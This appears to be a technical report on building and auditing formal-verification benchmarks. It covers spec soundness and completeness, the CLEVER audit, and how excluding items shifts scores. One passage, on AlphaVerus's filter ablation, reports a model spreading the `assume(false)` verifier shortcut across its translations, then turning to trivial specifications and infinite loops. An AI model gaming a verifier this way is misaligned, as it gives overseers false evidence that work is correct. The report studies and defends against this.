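In mathematics, the available libraries often matter more than the proof language. For example, a theorem about groups is laborious to state unless a library already defines groups.

Two ports of miniF2F kept very different numbers of theorems. *MiniF2F in Rocq* (2025) describes a translation into Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Language models translated 478 of the 488 statements, with up to 24 attempts for the difficult ones. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) describes a port to TLA+, a language for specifying software systems. TLA+'s standard proof libraries don't support real numbers or groups, so the researchers left out the theorems that need them and favored topics such as factorials and primes. They kept 81 theorems from miniF2F.

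The Rocq figure counts statements that Rocq accepts as valid, which is a weak test of whether they mean the same as the originals. Even so, the gap between 98% and 17% is far too large for faulty translations alone to explain. *ITPEval* (2026) evaluates five models on translation between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, and also finds that dependence on libraries is the strongest source of difficulty it measured. The best model translated 29.1% of theorem statements on the first attempt.

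An evaluator can also create a library gap by choice. *Verified hand-written Lean solutions to HumanEval* uses none of Lean's additional libraries, so contributors have to prove facts that most solutions need and the basic system lacks. An evaluator who banned libraries and also set a 40-minute limit would lose many items that an ordinary Lean user could prove.

### PutnamBench in three proof assistants

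*PUTNAMBENCH* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) translated problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students in North America. At release, the benchmark had 640 problems in both Lean and Isabelle, and 412 of them in Coq. Writing one problem in one language took about 25 minutes, and checking it took another 10.

PutnamBench formalized its problems in Lean first, often using subtypes, which let a programmer define "positive integers" as a type. Isabelle has no such mechanism, so PutnamBench states these restrictions in other ways there. This took extra time but excluded no problems, since all 640 have an Isabelle version.

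Some problems were left out because of gaps in the libraries. Lean's geometry library was too small for most geometry problems, and probability problems often needed a lot of supporting theory. The benchmark has 68 geometry problems and only 9 on probability. Coq has an extensive geometry library, GeoCoq, so a team that started with Coq might have chosen a different set of 640 problems.

Tsoukalas and colleagues had to combine several Coq libraries, and they worked on Coq last. They don't attribute the 228 problems missing from Coq to any single cause. Some may have been unfinished, so the gap doesn't show that Coq can express fewer Putnam problems than Lean can.

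About 60% of Putnam problems were also difficult to port because they ask for an answer as well as a proof. One asks for all functions with a certain property, and it can't be stated as a theorem until someone supplies those functions. miniF2F includes the answer in the statement of such problems, which removes much of the work. Tsoukalas and colleagues put the answer in a separate definition instead. An evaluator can leave it blank to preserve the original task, or fill it in to test only the proof.

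Tsoukalas and colleagues published no formal proofs. The contest's written solutions are good evidence that each theorem is true, but they can't rule out a mistake in the formal version. At release, the systems the team tested had together proved only six of the 640 problems. Bursuc and colleagues report that by August 2025 an AI system called Seed-Prover had proved more than half of the benchmark. If Tsoukalas and colleagues had kept only the problems proved at release, they would have discarded more than 300 valid items.

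## Finding references that pass the verifier but state the wrong task

A verifier checks a program only against its formal specification, but the task is written in English. A reference can therefore have a complete, accepted proof and still be defective, because its specification may not match the task.

In their tests of models on VeriContest, Xie and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write a specification, a program and a proof for LeetCode 34, the task of finding the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list. The model wrote a correct binary search but proved only that the result has two entries. Verus accepted the proof, and the program passed every test. This specification would be useless as a reference because a function that always returns [0, 0] also satisfies it.

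### Specifications that are too strict or too weak

Xie and colleagues call a specification *sound* if every program that solves the problem satisfies it, and *complete* if every program that satisfies it solves the problem. An unsound specification is too strict, so it rejects some correct programs, while an incomplete one is too weak, so it accepts some wrong ones.

Some researchers swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, calls a specification sound if it accepts only correct programs, which Xie and colleagues call complete. Anyone comparing defect counts from two benchmarks should first check how each defines these terms.

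Weakening a precondition makes the whole specification stricter, because a program has to handle more inputs. If the precondition did not require a sorted list, for example, a correct binary search for LeetCode 34 would no longer satisfy the full postcondition.

The reference proof is evidence of soundness but not of completeness, since it shows only that at least one correct program satisfies the specification. If each input has only one right output, that is enough to show soundness, because every correct program gives the same results. If several outputs are valid, the specification may still allow only the one that the reference program returns.

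In VeriContest's original specification for LeetCode 34, the reference program was correct but the postcondition was too weak. Take the list [5, 7, 7, 8] and the target value 7. Counting from zero, the right answer is [1, 2]. The postcondition also accepted [−9, −8]:

| Condition | Effect on [−9, −8] |
|---|---|
| The result has two entries | Satisfied |
| If the value is absent, both entries are −1 | None, because 7 is in the list |
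| If the first entry is −1, the value is absent | None, because the entry is −9 |
| If an entry is 0 or more, it is the correct position | None, because both entries are negative |
| Either both entries are −1 or neither is | Satisfied |

A program could return [−9, −8] whenever it found the value and still pass verification. Xie and colleagues fixed this by requiring each entry to be either −1 or non-negative.

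### Testing postconditions with wrong outputs

Xie and colleagues found this gap with negative tests, which pair a valid input with a wrong output. A complete postcondition rejects every such pair. Verus postconditions are logical statements that don't normally run as code, so the team built Post2Exe, which translates them into ordinary Rust programs.

The wrong outputs came from three sources. A language model wrote five subtly broken versions of each reference program, and the team kept those that passed some tests but not all. A mutation tool made small changes to the code, such as swapping operators. Finally, a script altered correct outputs directly, for instance by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list. The median problem has 2,610 negative tests.

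Post2Exe converted 854 of the 1,006 postconditions and exposed 60 as incomplete. The tests caught these faults even though experts had already reviewed the specifications.

The method can expose a gap in a postcondition only if one of the wrong outputs satisfies that postcondition. It doesn't examine preconditions, and it can't convert some of the more complex postconditions, such as those about infinitely many values. Post2Exe failed to convert 5.3% of the postconditions for LeetCode's Easy problems and 18.0% for its Hard ones.

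Some tasks have several valid answers, so a changed output isn't always wrong. When the specification accepts a negative test, someone should check that test by hand before tightening the specification, which could otherwise become too strict.

### Review by two experts

Two experts independently reviewed all 1,006 preconditions and the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't convert. They discussed every disagreement.

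| Part reviewed | Number | Initial agreement | Faults found | Faults that only one expert reported at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | 152 | 131 (86.2%) | 13 | 10 |
| Preconditions | 1,006 | 993 (98.7%) | 14 | 13 |

The agreement rates are high mainly because most specifications were fine, so they are less reassuring than they look. For 23 of the 27 faults, one of the two experts had initially accepted the specification. If the experts were equally good and worked independently, these numbers would mean each caught about a quarter of the faults and about 33 escaped both. That estimate is very rough because it depends on the four faults that both experts caught, but it is a good reason to expect that some faults remain. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

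They disagreed about LeetCode 1276, for example. The task is to make burgers that use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices, or to return an empty list if that is impossible. The original specification required T → F, where T means the result has two entries and F means the slices can be used up. An empty list satisfied this even when a solution existed. The experts replaced the condition with T ↔ F, which requires a two-entry result exactly when a solution exists.

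Xie and colleagues corrected 132 specifications, or 13.1% of the benchmark. They found 45 faults in the first expert review, 60 with Post2Exe, and 27 in the two later reviews.

### Searching for trivial solutions

AlphaVerus, Aggarwal and colleagues' system for translating Dafny programs into Verus, has three filters for bad translations. Rules reject programs that contain known shortcuts, such as `assume(false)`, which makes Verus accept anything. A language model then compares each translation with its source several times and rejects the translation if it finds a difference in enough of the comparisons. Another model tries to exploit the translated specification by writing 32 simple programs for it, such as one that returns an empty list. If any of them verifies, the system discards the translation.

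Aggarwal and colleagues tested how much the filters matter by removing them in a trial on 100 programs. The system reused its accepted translations as examples for later ones. After one translation with `assume(false)` was accepted, the model soon used that shortcut in all its translations. When the team blocked it, the model produced trivial specifications and programs with infinite loops instead.

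A search for trivial solutions works best on specifications with large gaps. It could easily miss the gap in LeetCode 34, where no constant answer passes. The program still has to return [−1, −1] when the value is absent, so an exploit needs a working search and a proof. The method also can't detect a specification that is too strict. If no program can satisfy it, every exploit fails and the specification looks sound.

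A simple program that passes the verifier isn't always exploiting a weak specification. For example, the correct solution to HumanEval's problem 23, which asks for the length of a string, is one line. An evaluator can run the simple program on the original tests and treat the specification as too weak only if the program fails them.

AlphaVerus discards flawed translations without trying to repair them. This is reasonable when collecting examples to improve a model, because other programs can replace the discarded ones. A benchmark port that did the same would lose tasks that a small correction could save.

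### Comparing a translation with its source

For the vericoding benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues used a language model to compare each translated specification with its source and check that the preconditions and postconditions were preserved. This catches obvious errors, such as a postcondition replaced by "true".

To see what got through, Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successful solutions for each source in each language. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. These rates may not hold for the whole benchmark, because weak specifications are easier to satisfy and so probably appear more often among successes, while impossible ones don't appear at all. Bursuc and colleagues point out that the faulty specifications are still valid tasks for testing whether a model can write verified code. However, they differ from the intended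 tasks, which matters if the evaluator wants to compare the results with the original benchmark.

A judge that compares a translation with its source can't find mistakes in the source. The vericoding benchmark's Lean version of HumanEval consists of CLEVER's 161 items, all of which passed the benchmark's checks. A later audit found flaws in about half of CLEVER's reference specifications.

### The CLEVER audit

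Thakur and colleagues described CLEVER's handwritten specifications as complete. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026) checked all 161 items with three agent systems: Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, in OpenHands.

For each item, an agent wrote its own specification from the English description and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference specification. In separate runs, the agents wrote programs and tried to prove that the programs met the reference specification. Each system had one attempt per item in each run. Proof attempts could take up to an hour, or four hours for Kimi, which ran on slower local hardware.

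After each attempt, the agent reported one of four flags:

| Flag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| OK | The agent finished, and Lean accepted the result |
| FAIL | The agent couldn't finish |
| ISSUE | The task is impossible because of a fault, which the agent must support with an argument |
| MISMATCH | The two specifications differ, but both are reasonable readings of the description |

The agents compared specifications under several prompts. One prompt gave only basic instructions, and another added writing advice, examples and test cases. Claude also did a third run on 105 items it hadn't matched in its second, proposing up to four readings of each description.

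Sosso and colleagues combined Claude's comparison runs into one verdict per item. If any run found a fault in the reference, they labeled the item an ISSUE, even if another run had succeeded. They inspected Claude's work by hand and sent every finding to the CLEVER team, who reviewed and accepted them all.

The verdicts were 81 ISSUE, 65 OK, 13 MISMATCH and 2 FAIL. Of the 81 items marked ISSUE, 80 have a flawed reference specification. The other, problem 160, has a faulty helper function that returns nothing when a calculation divides by zero, and the rest of the item can't handle that result.

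Sosso and colleagues also list four items as infeasible because of parts that a model isn't allowed to change. Problem 160 is one. Two others rest on open conjectures: problem 39 on prime Fibonacci numbers, and problem 123 on whether the Collatz sequence always reaches 1. (That sequence halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1.)

The fourth, problem 32, is more debatable. It requires a root of a polynomial, given as a rational number. The polynomial x³ + 2 has no rational root, so an exact solution is impossible. But the reference specification, as Thakur and colleagues print it, requires only a number at which the polynomial is within a millionth of zero. Every polynomial of odd degree has such a rational number, so the item seems solvable under its own reference, although no system solved it.

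Some items are on two of these lists. In total, 95 of the 161 have at least one problem.

### What was wrong with the specifications

Sosso and colleagues sorted the faults by type. Five items have two types of fault, so the counts add up to 85.

| Type of fault | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "And" or "if" used wrongly for a condition | 15 | Problem 49: no answer is possible when the divisor is 0 |
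| Missing parentheses | 12 | Problem 23: wrong string lengths pass |
| Requirement applied to invalid inputs | 7 | Problem 67: badly formed text makes the task impossible |
| "Or" or "there exists" clause that is too easy to satisfy | 5 | Problem 12: the result need not be the longest string |
| Natural-number arithmetic | 4 | Problem 153: a negative score becomes 0 |
| Default value for a missing element | 4 | Problem 64: an empty string appears to start with the vowel "A" |
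| Mismatched types | 3 | Problem 100: a list must have a negative length |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | Problem 89: the cipher shifts letters the wrong way |
| Missing constraint | 8 | Problem 138: zero counts as a positive even number |
| Missing special case | 4 | Problem 5: a list with one element gains a separator |
| Unnecessary constraint | 2 | Problem 71: the tolerance is too tight for an answer rounded to two decimals |

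The first seven types are mistakes in expressing an idea in Lean, and they affect 48 of the 80 flawed specifications. Problem 49 asks for the remainder r when 2ⁿ is divided by p. In outline, the reference requires

(p > 0) ∧ (r = 2ⁿ mod p),

where ∧ means "and". The intended condition was

(p > 0) → (r = 2ⁿ mod p).

When p is 0, the first version is false for every r, while the second is true for every r. A Python test suite could avoid p = 0, but a Lean proof has to cover every input, so this one case makes the item infeasible.

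Problem 72 has the opposite fault. A function should return true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is within a limit. Let R mean that the result is true, P that the list is a palindrome, and W that the sum is within the limit. The reference is

(R → P) ∧ (R → W) ∧ (¬P → ¬R) ∧ (¬W → ¬R),

where ¬ means "not". The last two parts only restate the first two. All four are true whenever R is false, so a function that always returns false passes. The specification lacks (P ∧ W) → R.

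Thakur and colleagues printed this specification as an example of good practice. They were trying to avoid the simpler R ↔ (P ∧ W), which is correct but reveals the answer, because a model could copy it almost directly into its program. Even a basic search for trivial solutions would have exposed the flaw in the replacement.

The fault in problem 23 is easy to overlook when reading the code. Let A mean that the result is 0, B that the string is empty, and C that removing one character reduces the length by 1. The specification should be (A ↔ B) ∧ C, but it omits the parentheses, so Lean parses it as A ↔ (B ∧ C). For a non-empty string, B is false, so the condition requires only that the result isn't 0, and a function that returns 1 for every non-empty string passes.

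The reference for Problem 103, the rounded average from the start of this report, states the wrong task. It rounds every half down, so the average of 1 and 2 becomes 1, while Python's rule gives 2. The example in the prompt that rounds 26.5 to 26 fits both rules, which may be why neither GPT-5.4 nor Kimi reported the fault.

The 13 MISMATCH items have descriptions that allow more than one reading. Problem 30 asks for the positive numbers in a list. The reference allows them in any order, while the agents' specifications kept the original order. GPT-5.4 called this a fault in the reference, and an evaluator porting HumanEval could reasonably agree, since the Python tests compare lists in order.

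### Faults that other checks missed

Solving an item often fails to reveal that its specification is wrong. Of the 81 ISSUE items, Claude wrote programs and proved them correct for 34, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi for 24. Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the flawed references. Comparing the reference with a newly written specification exposed most of the rest.

That comparison has a weakness of its own. CLEVER's equivalence theorem has the form

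∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x)).

The equivalence theorem requires that any program f that satisfies one specification on every input x also satisfies the other. If no program can satisfy either specification, the theorem is trivially true. Claude proved two such empty equivalences, for problems 67 and 160. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a working program for each.

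Random testing also found far fewer faults. An earlier check of CLEVER reportedly tried many generated inputs and flagged 18 items. Negative tests written along with the specifications may do better. In a preliminary experiment, Sosso and colleagues found faults in 17 of 49 CLEVER items but in only 6 of VERINA's 189. For VERINA, Ye and colleagues had made at least three negative tests from most positive ones, and at least two researchers had reviewed every item. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, and some of the faults were in programs, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

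### Do models blame the items they fail?

A model could label an item broken only because it failed to solve it. The audit's instructions allowed this, since an attempt could end with ISSUE. Claude's verdicts also determined which items counted as flawed, so Claude's agreement with those labels is little evidence that they are correct.

The other two systems provide better evidence. GPT-5.4 found a fault in the reference for 76 of the 81 ISSUE items, and Kimi found one for 62. Among the 80 remaining items, GPT-5.4 found a fault in the reference for 8 and Kimi for 1. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for Kimi.

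Kimi, the weakest of the systems, reported the fewest faulty references, even though it failed or ran out of time in 170 of 805 proof attempts, compared with 59 for GPT-5.4 and 27 for Claude. This suggests that the systems weren't reporting references as faulty just because their proofs failed. Results from an older model, GPT-5.1, on a random sample of 16 items point the same way. It completed 31 of 80 proof attempts, while GPT-5.4 completed 52, but it reported the reference as faulty for 7 of the 9 flawed items and none of the other 7.

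GPT-5.4 seems too quick to report faults. Five of its 8 disputed reports concern items with more than one reasonable reading, and in all 8 cases it also proved a program correct against the reference it had criticized. Those proofs don't show that the references are correct, because a program can satisfy a specification that is too weak.

The CLEVER team accepted every finding, though it had, if anything, a motive to defend its specifications. This is strong support for the findings, especially since many of the faults come with a counterexample that anyone can check. But the findings the team reviewed came with arguments, and no one examined the other items as closely. An agent can also repeat a reference's mistake and then prove its own specification equivalent to the reference, as GPT-5.4 did on two items and Kimi on one. The count of 80 is therefore more likely to be too low than too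 high.

### Repairing or excluding flawed references

Most of these items are worth repairing. Excluding all 80 would halve CLEVER, and more than half of the 80 have a sound underlying task that was written incorrectly in Lean. The corrections are going into CLEVER's next release.

| Defect | Best response |
|---|---|
| Missing parentheses, or "and" where "if" was meant | Repair |
| Specification too weak | Add the missing constraint and prove the reference program again |
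| Wrong meaning | Rewrite from the description and tests, or exclude if these conflict |
| Several reasonable readings | Clarify the prompt, or accept each reading |
| Faulty helper function | Repair it and recheck every item that uses it |
| Task depends on an open conjecture | Exclude, or limit the task and treat it as a new item |

Models can do much of the repair work. In the preliminary experiment, Claude Code proposed corrections for all 17 faulty CLEVER items, and the best proof system proved 15 of the corrected versions. A successful proof doesn't show that the correction matches the task, so each repaired specification needs the same negative tests and review as a new one. Xie and colleagues reviewed every revised problem again.

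An ambiguous item may need different treatment in different parts of a benchmark. In problem 30, a specification that preserves the order of the list is a reasonable interpretation of the prompt, but it can't be proved equivalent to the reference. A model that writes this specification can still write a program that meets the reference. An evaluator who can't clarify the prompt could drop the item from the specification score and keep it in the programming score.

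A step limit would make the Collatz item provable but would change the task, as it would for the prime Fibonacci item. If the score has to remain comparable with HumanEval, it is better to exclude the item, which can be restored if someone proves the conjecture.

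## Calculating what exclusions do to a score

After these checks, an evaluator has a retained set and a list of excluded items. The reported score covers only the retained set. The difference between this score and the score on the original benchmark depends on how many items were excluded and how well the model would have done on them.

### The score on the full set

Suppose an evaluator keeps a share r of the original items, and a model scores p on them. Let q be the score the model would get on the excluded items. Its score on the full set, S, is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

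S = rp + (1 − r)q

The evaluator knows the share of items kept (r) and the model's score on them (p), but usually not its score on the excluded items (q). Since q is between 0 and 1, the full-set score S must lie between rp and rp + (1 − r). The width of that range equals the excluded share, so if 10% of the items are dropped, the possible values of S span 10 percentage points.

COBOLEval keeps 146 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the retained fraction r is 0.89. The model that Dau and colleagues trained on COBOL scored 49% on those 146. Its score on the full set would be 43.6% if it failed all 18 missing problems and 54.6% if it solved them all.

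The formula also gives the size of the change:

p − S = (1 − r)(p − q)

Filtering raises a score when the excluded items are harder for the model than the retained ones, and lowers it when they are easier. Dropping items at random barely changes the score.

Exclusions can also change which of two models is ahead. If one model leads by d on the retained items, and r is the share of items retained, its lead on the full set is at least rd − (1 − r). The order therefore stays the same whenever d is larger than (1 − r)/r. For COBOLEval, that threshold is 12.3 points. A five-point lead could reverse, but only if the weaker model did far better on the 18 missing problems.

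What the evaluator can assume about q depends on why the items are missing:

| Excluded items | Value of q |
|---|---|
| Trivial | 1, because an empty answer passes |
| Unverifiable | Unknown, anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Defective | Unknown until someone repairs the item, because the current result partly reflects the fault |
| Infeasible | None |

q has no meaning for infeasible items, because every model would score 0 on them whatever its ability. The evaluator should subtract these items from the original total before calculating r. For example, a task that asks for an SQL query should not count toward the total for a Rust benchmark.

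A COBOL programmer could probably write some of the 18 missing COBOL problems, so reporting a range is more honest than reporting 49% alone. The single figure would be enough only if the label "infeasible" applied to all 18.

### Verus-Bench with the excluded tasks put back

*AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the Verus-Bench set of 150 Rust proof tasks, reports counts detailed enough to calculate scores under several assumptions. The AutoVerus system, which runs GPT-4o through a series of specialized agents, proved 137 of the tasks in up to three tries each. A baseline that prompted GPT-4o repeatedly for up to ten minutes per task proved 67.

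The team excluded 88 trivial tasks. Another 42 were missing for reasons related to Verus: 8 exercises the team didn't translate, 31 programs that need non-linear arithmetic, and 3 that no longer verified. The calculation omits four near-duplicates because counting them would give the same tasks extra weight.

| Tasks counted | AutoVerus | Baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 150 retained tasks | 137 (91.3%) | 67 (44.7%) | 46.7 points |
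| With the 88 trivial tasks as successes | 225 of 238 (94.5%) | 155 of 238 (65.1%) | 29.4 points |
| With the 42 other tasks as failures | 137 of 192 (71.4%) | 67 of 192 (34.9%) | 36.5 points |
| With all 130 | 225 of 280 (80.4%) | 155 of 280 (55.4%) | 25.0 points |

Only the first row contains scores that Yang and colleagues reported. The other rows are new calculations from their counts, on the assumption that both systems would solve every trivial task.

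AutoVerus leads by 70 tasks in every row, but its lead in percentage points shrinks by almost half as the total grows. On the retained tasks, AutoVerus proved twice as many as the baseline. Adding the trivial tasks cuts that ratio to about 1.5, while adding the 42 failures leaves it unchanged. Someone could therefore make AutoVerus look better or worse by choosing which tasks to exclude, without changing any results.

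For a benchmark that tests proof writing, the first row is the most useful, because a trivial task requires no work from the model. How to treat the other 42 is less clear. Counting them as failures assumes that neither system could prove any of them, but the results by source suggest that AutoVerus might prove many. The 31 non-linear programs come from Diffy, and AutoVerus proved all 38 of the retained Diffy programs, while the baseline proved only 5. If each system proved the 31 excluded programs at the same rate as the retained Diffy programs, AutoVerus would score 92.8% and the baseline 39.3%, widening the gap to 53.5 points.

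Non-linear arithmetic is difficult for Verus's solver, so that estimate is probably too generous to AutoVerus. But AutoVerus would still lead by 137 tasks to 109 even if it solved none of the 42 and the baseline solved them all.

The original total is also debatable. CloverBench, one of the sources, contains 60 programs, but only 39 had a Verus translation for the team to consider. Counting the other 21 as failures too would lower AutoVerus's 71.4% to 64.3%. The 23 tasks from tutorials and libraries have no published list of rejected candidates, so nobody can calculate r for them.

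These results are also old, since they come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer models on the 150 tasks, with three samples per task and up to ten verifier checks per sample. Anthropic's Opus 5 solved 149 tasks, or 99.3%. If the 42 other tasks are added back, its score lies between 77.6% (none of them solved) and 99.5% (all solved), so almost all the remaining uncertainty about this model comes from tasks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

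A change in the experimental setup can matter more than the exclusions. *KVerus* (2026), which presents a newer proof-writing system, reports a rerun of AutoVerus on the same 150 tasks. AutoVerus proved only 87 of them, two fewer than a simple prompting baseline and 33 percentage points below its published score.

### VeriContest's shift towards easy problems

Bounds are less helpful when most of the items are missing. VeriContest contains 1,006 of the 3,654 problems that Xie and colleagues screened. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved 139 of the 1,006 (13.8%) on the first attempt. Its score on all 3,654 would be between 3.8% and 76.3%, though many of the excluded problems have no meaningful q. Even on the 1,360 problems that the team tried to verify, the range is 10.2% to 36.3%.

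The evaluator can get a narrower estimate by using what is known about the missing problems. For VeriContest, that is their difficulty, since filtering removed hard problems more often than easy ones:

| Difficulty | Before filtering | After screening | Final set | GPT-5.5's proof score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode Easy | 25.8% | 40.2% | 49.7% | 16.7% |
| LeetCode Medium | 50.5% | 43.5% | 41.8% | 6.6% |
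| LeetCode Hard | 23.7% | 16.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Codeforces 800–1000 | 29.3% | 42.5% | 55.6% | 30.4% |
| Codeforces 1100–1300 | 22.1% | 28.3% | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| Codeforces 1400–1900 | 48.6% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 3.7% |

Easy problems made up about a quarter of the LeetCode pool but almost half of the final LeetCode set (359 of 722). GPT-5.5 did best on the easiest problems in both sources, so the larger share of easy problems raised its score.

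To estimate the size of this effect, multiply the score in each difficulty group by that group's original share, then add the results. For LeetCode:

0.258 × 16.7% + 0.505 × 6.6% + 0.237 × 6.6% = 9.2%

GPT-5.5's actual score on the retained LeetCode problems is 11.6%. The same calculation lowers its Codeforces score from 19.4% to 12.2%. When the two sources are combined in the final benchmark's proportions, the overall score falls from 13.8% to about 10.1%. Xie and colleagues don't report these reweighted scores, which are new calculations from their tables.

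Reweighting also removes the difference between the two leading models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13.5% on proofs, 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5, but it did better on the middle groups. With the original difficulty mix, both models score 10.1%. A lead of 0.3 points is not strong evidence that GPT-5.5 is better, and this one depends on how many easy problems the benchmark contains.

The same shift hardly affects the score for ordinary programming. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for at least 95.8% of the problems at every difficulty level, and reweighting raises its LeetCode coding score only from 97.1% to 97.7%. A change in the mix affects a score only to the extent that the model's results differ between groups.

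The calculation assumes that the excluded problems resemble retained problems of the same difficulty. This is doubtful because LeetCode's labels describe how hard a problem is to solve, which can be very different from how hard the solution is to verify. A Medium problem whose proof ran out of time is presumably harder to prove than one whose proof didn't. The reweighted 10.1% is therefore probably still too high for the missing problems that Verus can express.

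Some of the groups are also very small. GPT-5.5 proved only 2 of the 54 hardest Codeforces problems, but that group carries almost half the weight in the reweighted Codeforces score. Proving one more would have raised that score by 0.9 points.

A filter can remove problems without changing a benchmark's mix of sources and difficulty levels. Xie and colleagues also made VeriContest Lite, a 300-problem version for cheaper testing. They first ruled out problems with features such as images in the description or slow reference programs, which left 914 of the 1,006. Then they set the number of problems from each source and difficulty group in proportion to the full benchmark. When their random draw picked an ineligible problem, they replaced it with the eligible problem in the same group whose reference proof was closest in length. Across ten models and six tasks, every Lite score is within 2.9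 points of the full score. Because Lite copies the full benchmark's mix, it is also weighted towards easy problems.

### Adding problems and testing newer models

The formula can also show when added items don't explain a change in a score. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5.5's scores on an earlier version of the benchmark, whose main set had 946 problems. GPT-5.5 proved 132 of them (13.95%). If nothing else had changed, the seven additional successes on the later version would have come from its 60 added problems, making q about 12%.

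But GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications rose from 48.3% to 57.2% between the two versions. Even a perfect result on all 60 new problems would have raised it only to 51.4%. Something else must have changed, such as the reference specifications or how the team scored the answers.

GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and newer models do far better. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the programs correct for all 1,007 problems in the benchmark's September version. They translated the programs and specifications into Lean and allowed up to 40 submissions per proof, but the model never needed more than seven. They also tried the benchmark's own Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and Opus 5.5 proved 49 within ten attempts, including 18 on the first. The reference proofs were already public when the model was released,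 so it may have seen some of them.

A model that solves every retained problem scores 100% with any difficulty mix, so reweighting has no effect. Only the excluded problems can lower its score on the original pool. If Opus 5.5 can prove all 1,006 problems in the current version, its score on the 1,360 that the team attempted lies between 74% and 100%.

### CLEVER's sound and flawed items

Filtering inflated VeriContest's scores by removing hard problems. In CLEVER, the Lean version of HumanEval, flawed items in the full set made models look worse than they were. Sosso and colleagues identified 80 items whose reference specifications and helper functions were sound. They had already scored the models on every item, so we know the results on the other 81 and don't need to guess q.

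| Claude Opus 4.6's results | All 161 items | Sound items | Remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification proved equivalent to the reference | 59 (36.6%) | 58 of 80 (72.5%) | 1 of 81 (1.2%) |
| Program proved correct against the reference | 104 (64.6%) | 70 of 78 (89.7%) | 34 of 83 (41.0%) |
| Both | 55 (34.2%) | 55 of 78 (70.5%) | 0 of 83 (0%) |

The specification row comes from a run with a simple prompt. The last row accepts a matching specification from either of two prompts. The rows with programs have two fewer sound items because, according to the audit, problems 32 and 123 can't be completed for other reasons. The last column follows by subtraction.

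Removing the flawed items doubled Claude's specification score and removed only one of its successes. The higher score is the better measure here. A correct specification can't be equivalent to an incorrect reference, so the 1.2% in the last column mostly reflects CLEVER's mistakes.

The program score rose less because a program can satisfy a flawed specification that is too weak, so excluding the flawed items removes undeserved successes along with unfair failures.

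The exclusions also widened the gaps between models. With the simple prompt, Claude matched 59 references and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 matched 34, a difference of 15.5 points on the full set. On the sound items, they matched 58 and 33, a difference of 31.3 points. Each model lost one match, so the gap grew only because the number of items halved.

Claude's verdicts determined which items counted as flawed, so its score might have benefited more than the others. If Claude failed to match a reference and then judged the reference to be flawed, that failure no longer counted against it. The results show no such advantage, since all three scores almost exactly doubled. GPT-5.4 rose from 30.4% to 60.0% and Kimi from 21.1% to 41.3%.

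A second measure in the audit does depend on those verdicts. Sosso and colleagues call a generated specification valid if the agent judges it a reasonable reading of the task, even when it doesn't match the reference. By that measure, Claude's score falls from 91.3% on all items to 87.5% on the sound ones. When Claude judges only the reference to be wrong, its own specification counts as valid, but the item is dropped from the sound set. The rule therefore tends to remove Claude's successes on this measure, so the lower score doesn't mean the sound items are harder.

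### Keeping only the items that models solve

Some evaluators keep only the items that chosen models can solve, to avoid checking each one. This removes hard items along with impossible ones.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, used this method for a benchmark of agents that receive unclear or mistaken instructions. They gave three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) tasks from two existing benchmarks, with complete and correct instructions, and kept only the tasks that at least two models solved. This left 200 tasks on databases and operating systems, and 150 that use online services.

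The published success rates for the operating-system tasks were 29.17%, 25.69% and 40.97%, which fit a total of 144 candidates. Llama had the highest rate, so it solved about 59 tasks, but the benchmark kept only 41. The rule therefore excluded at least 18 tasks that Llama had solved, which a rule requiring only one success would have kept.

A simple example shows how strongly a two-of-three rule favors easy items. Suppose each model has the same chance s of solving an item, and the three attempts are independent. The chance that the item survives is 3s² − 2s³. Take 300 items, divided equally between three levels of difficulty:

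| Chance of solving each item | Items before | Expected number kept |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 97 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 20% | 100 | 10 |

A model with these chances would score 53% on the full set. A new model of the same ability would score 73% on the retained items, because most of the difficult items are gone.

The three models used for filtering would have an even higher expected score, 85%, if the evaluator reported the same attempts that determined the selection. The extra 12 points come from luck. An item stays in partly because the models happened to solve it, and the reported score counts those lucky successes again. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls this practice a form of circular analysis. Running the filter models again on the retained items removes the extra 12 points but not the 20 that come from the easier mix.

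Bao and colleagues avoid this circularity by testing newer models than the ones used for filtering. With clear instructions, GPT-5.2 scored 91.0% on the database and operating-system tasks, and Qwen3 scored 91.8%. The filter models scored between 26% and 56% on the original candidates. The newer models are more capable, but they were also tested on an easier set, so we can't tell from these results how much each difference raised the scores.

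The filter is reasonable because the benchmark measures how much worse an agent does when its instructions are faulty. GPT-5.2's score fell from 91.0% to 50.0% when the user's goal was unclear. If most of the tasks had been impossible from the start, the score couldn't have fallen much. But the 91.0% doesn't measure GPT-5.2's general ability on such tasks, and the decline might be different on the harder ones that the filter removed.

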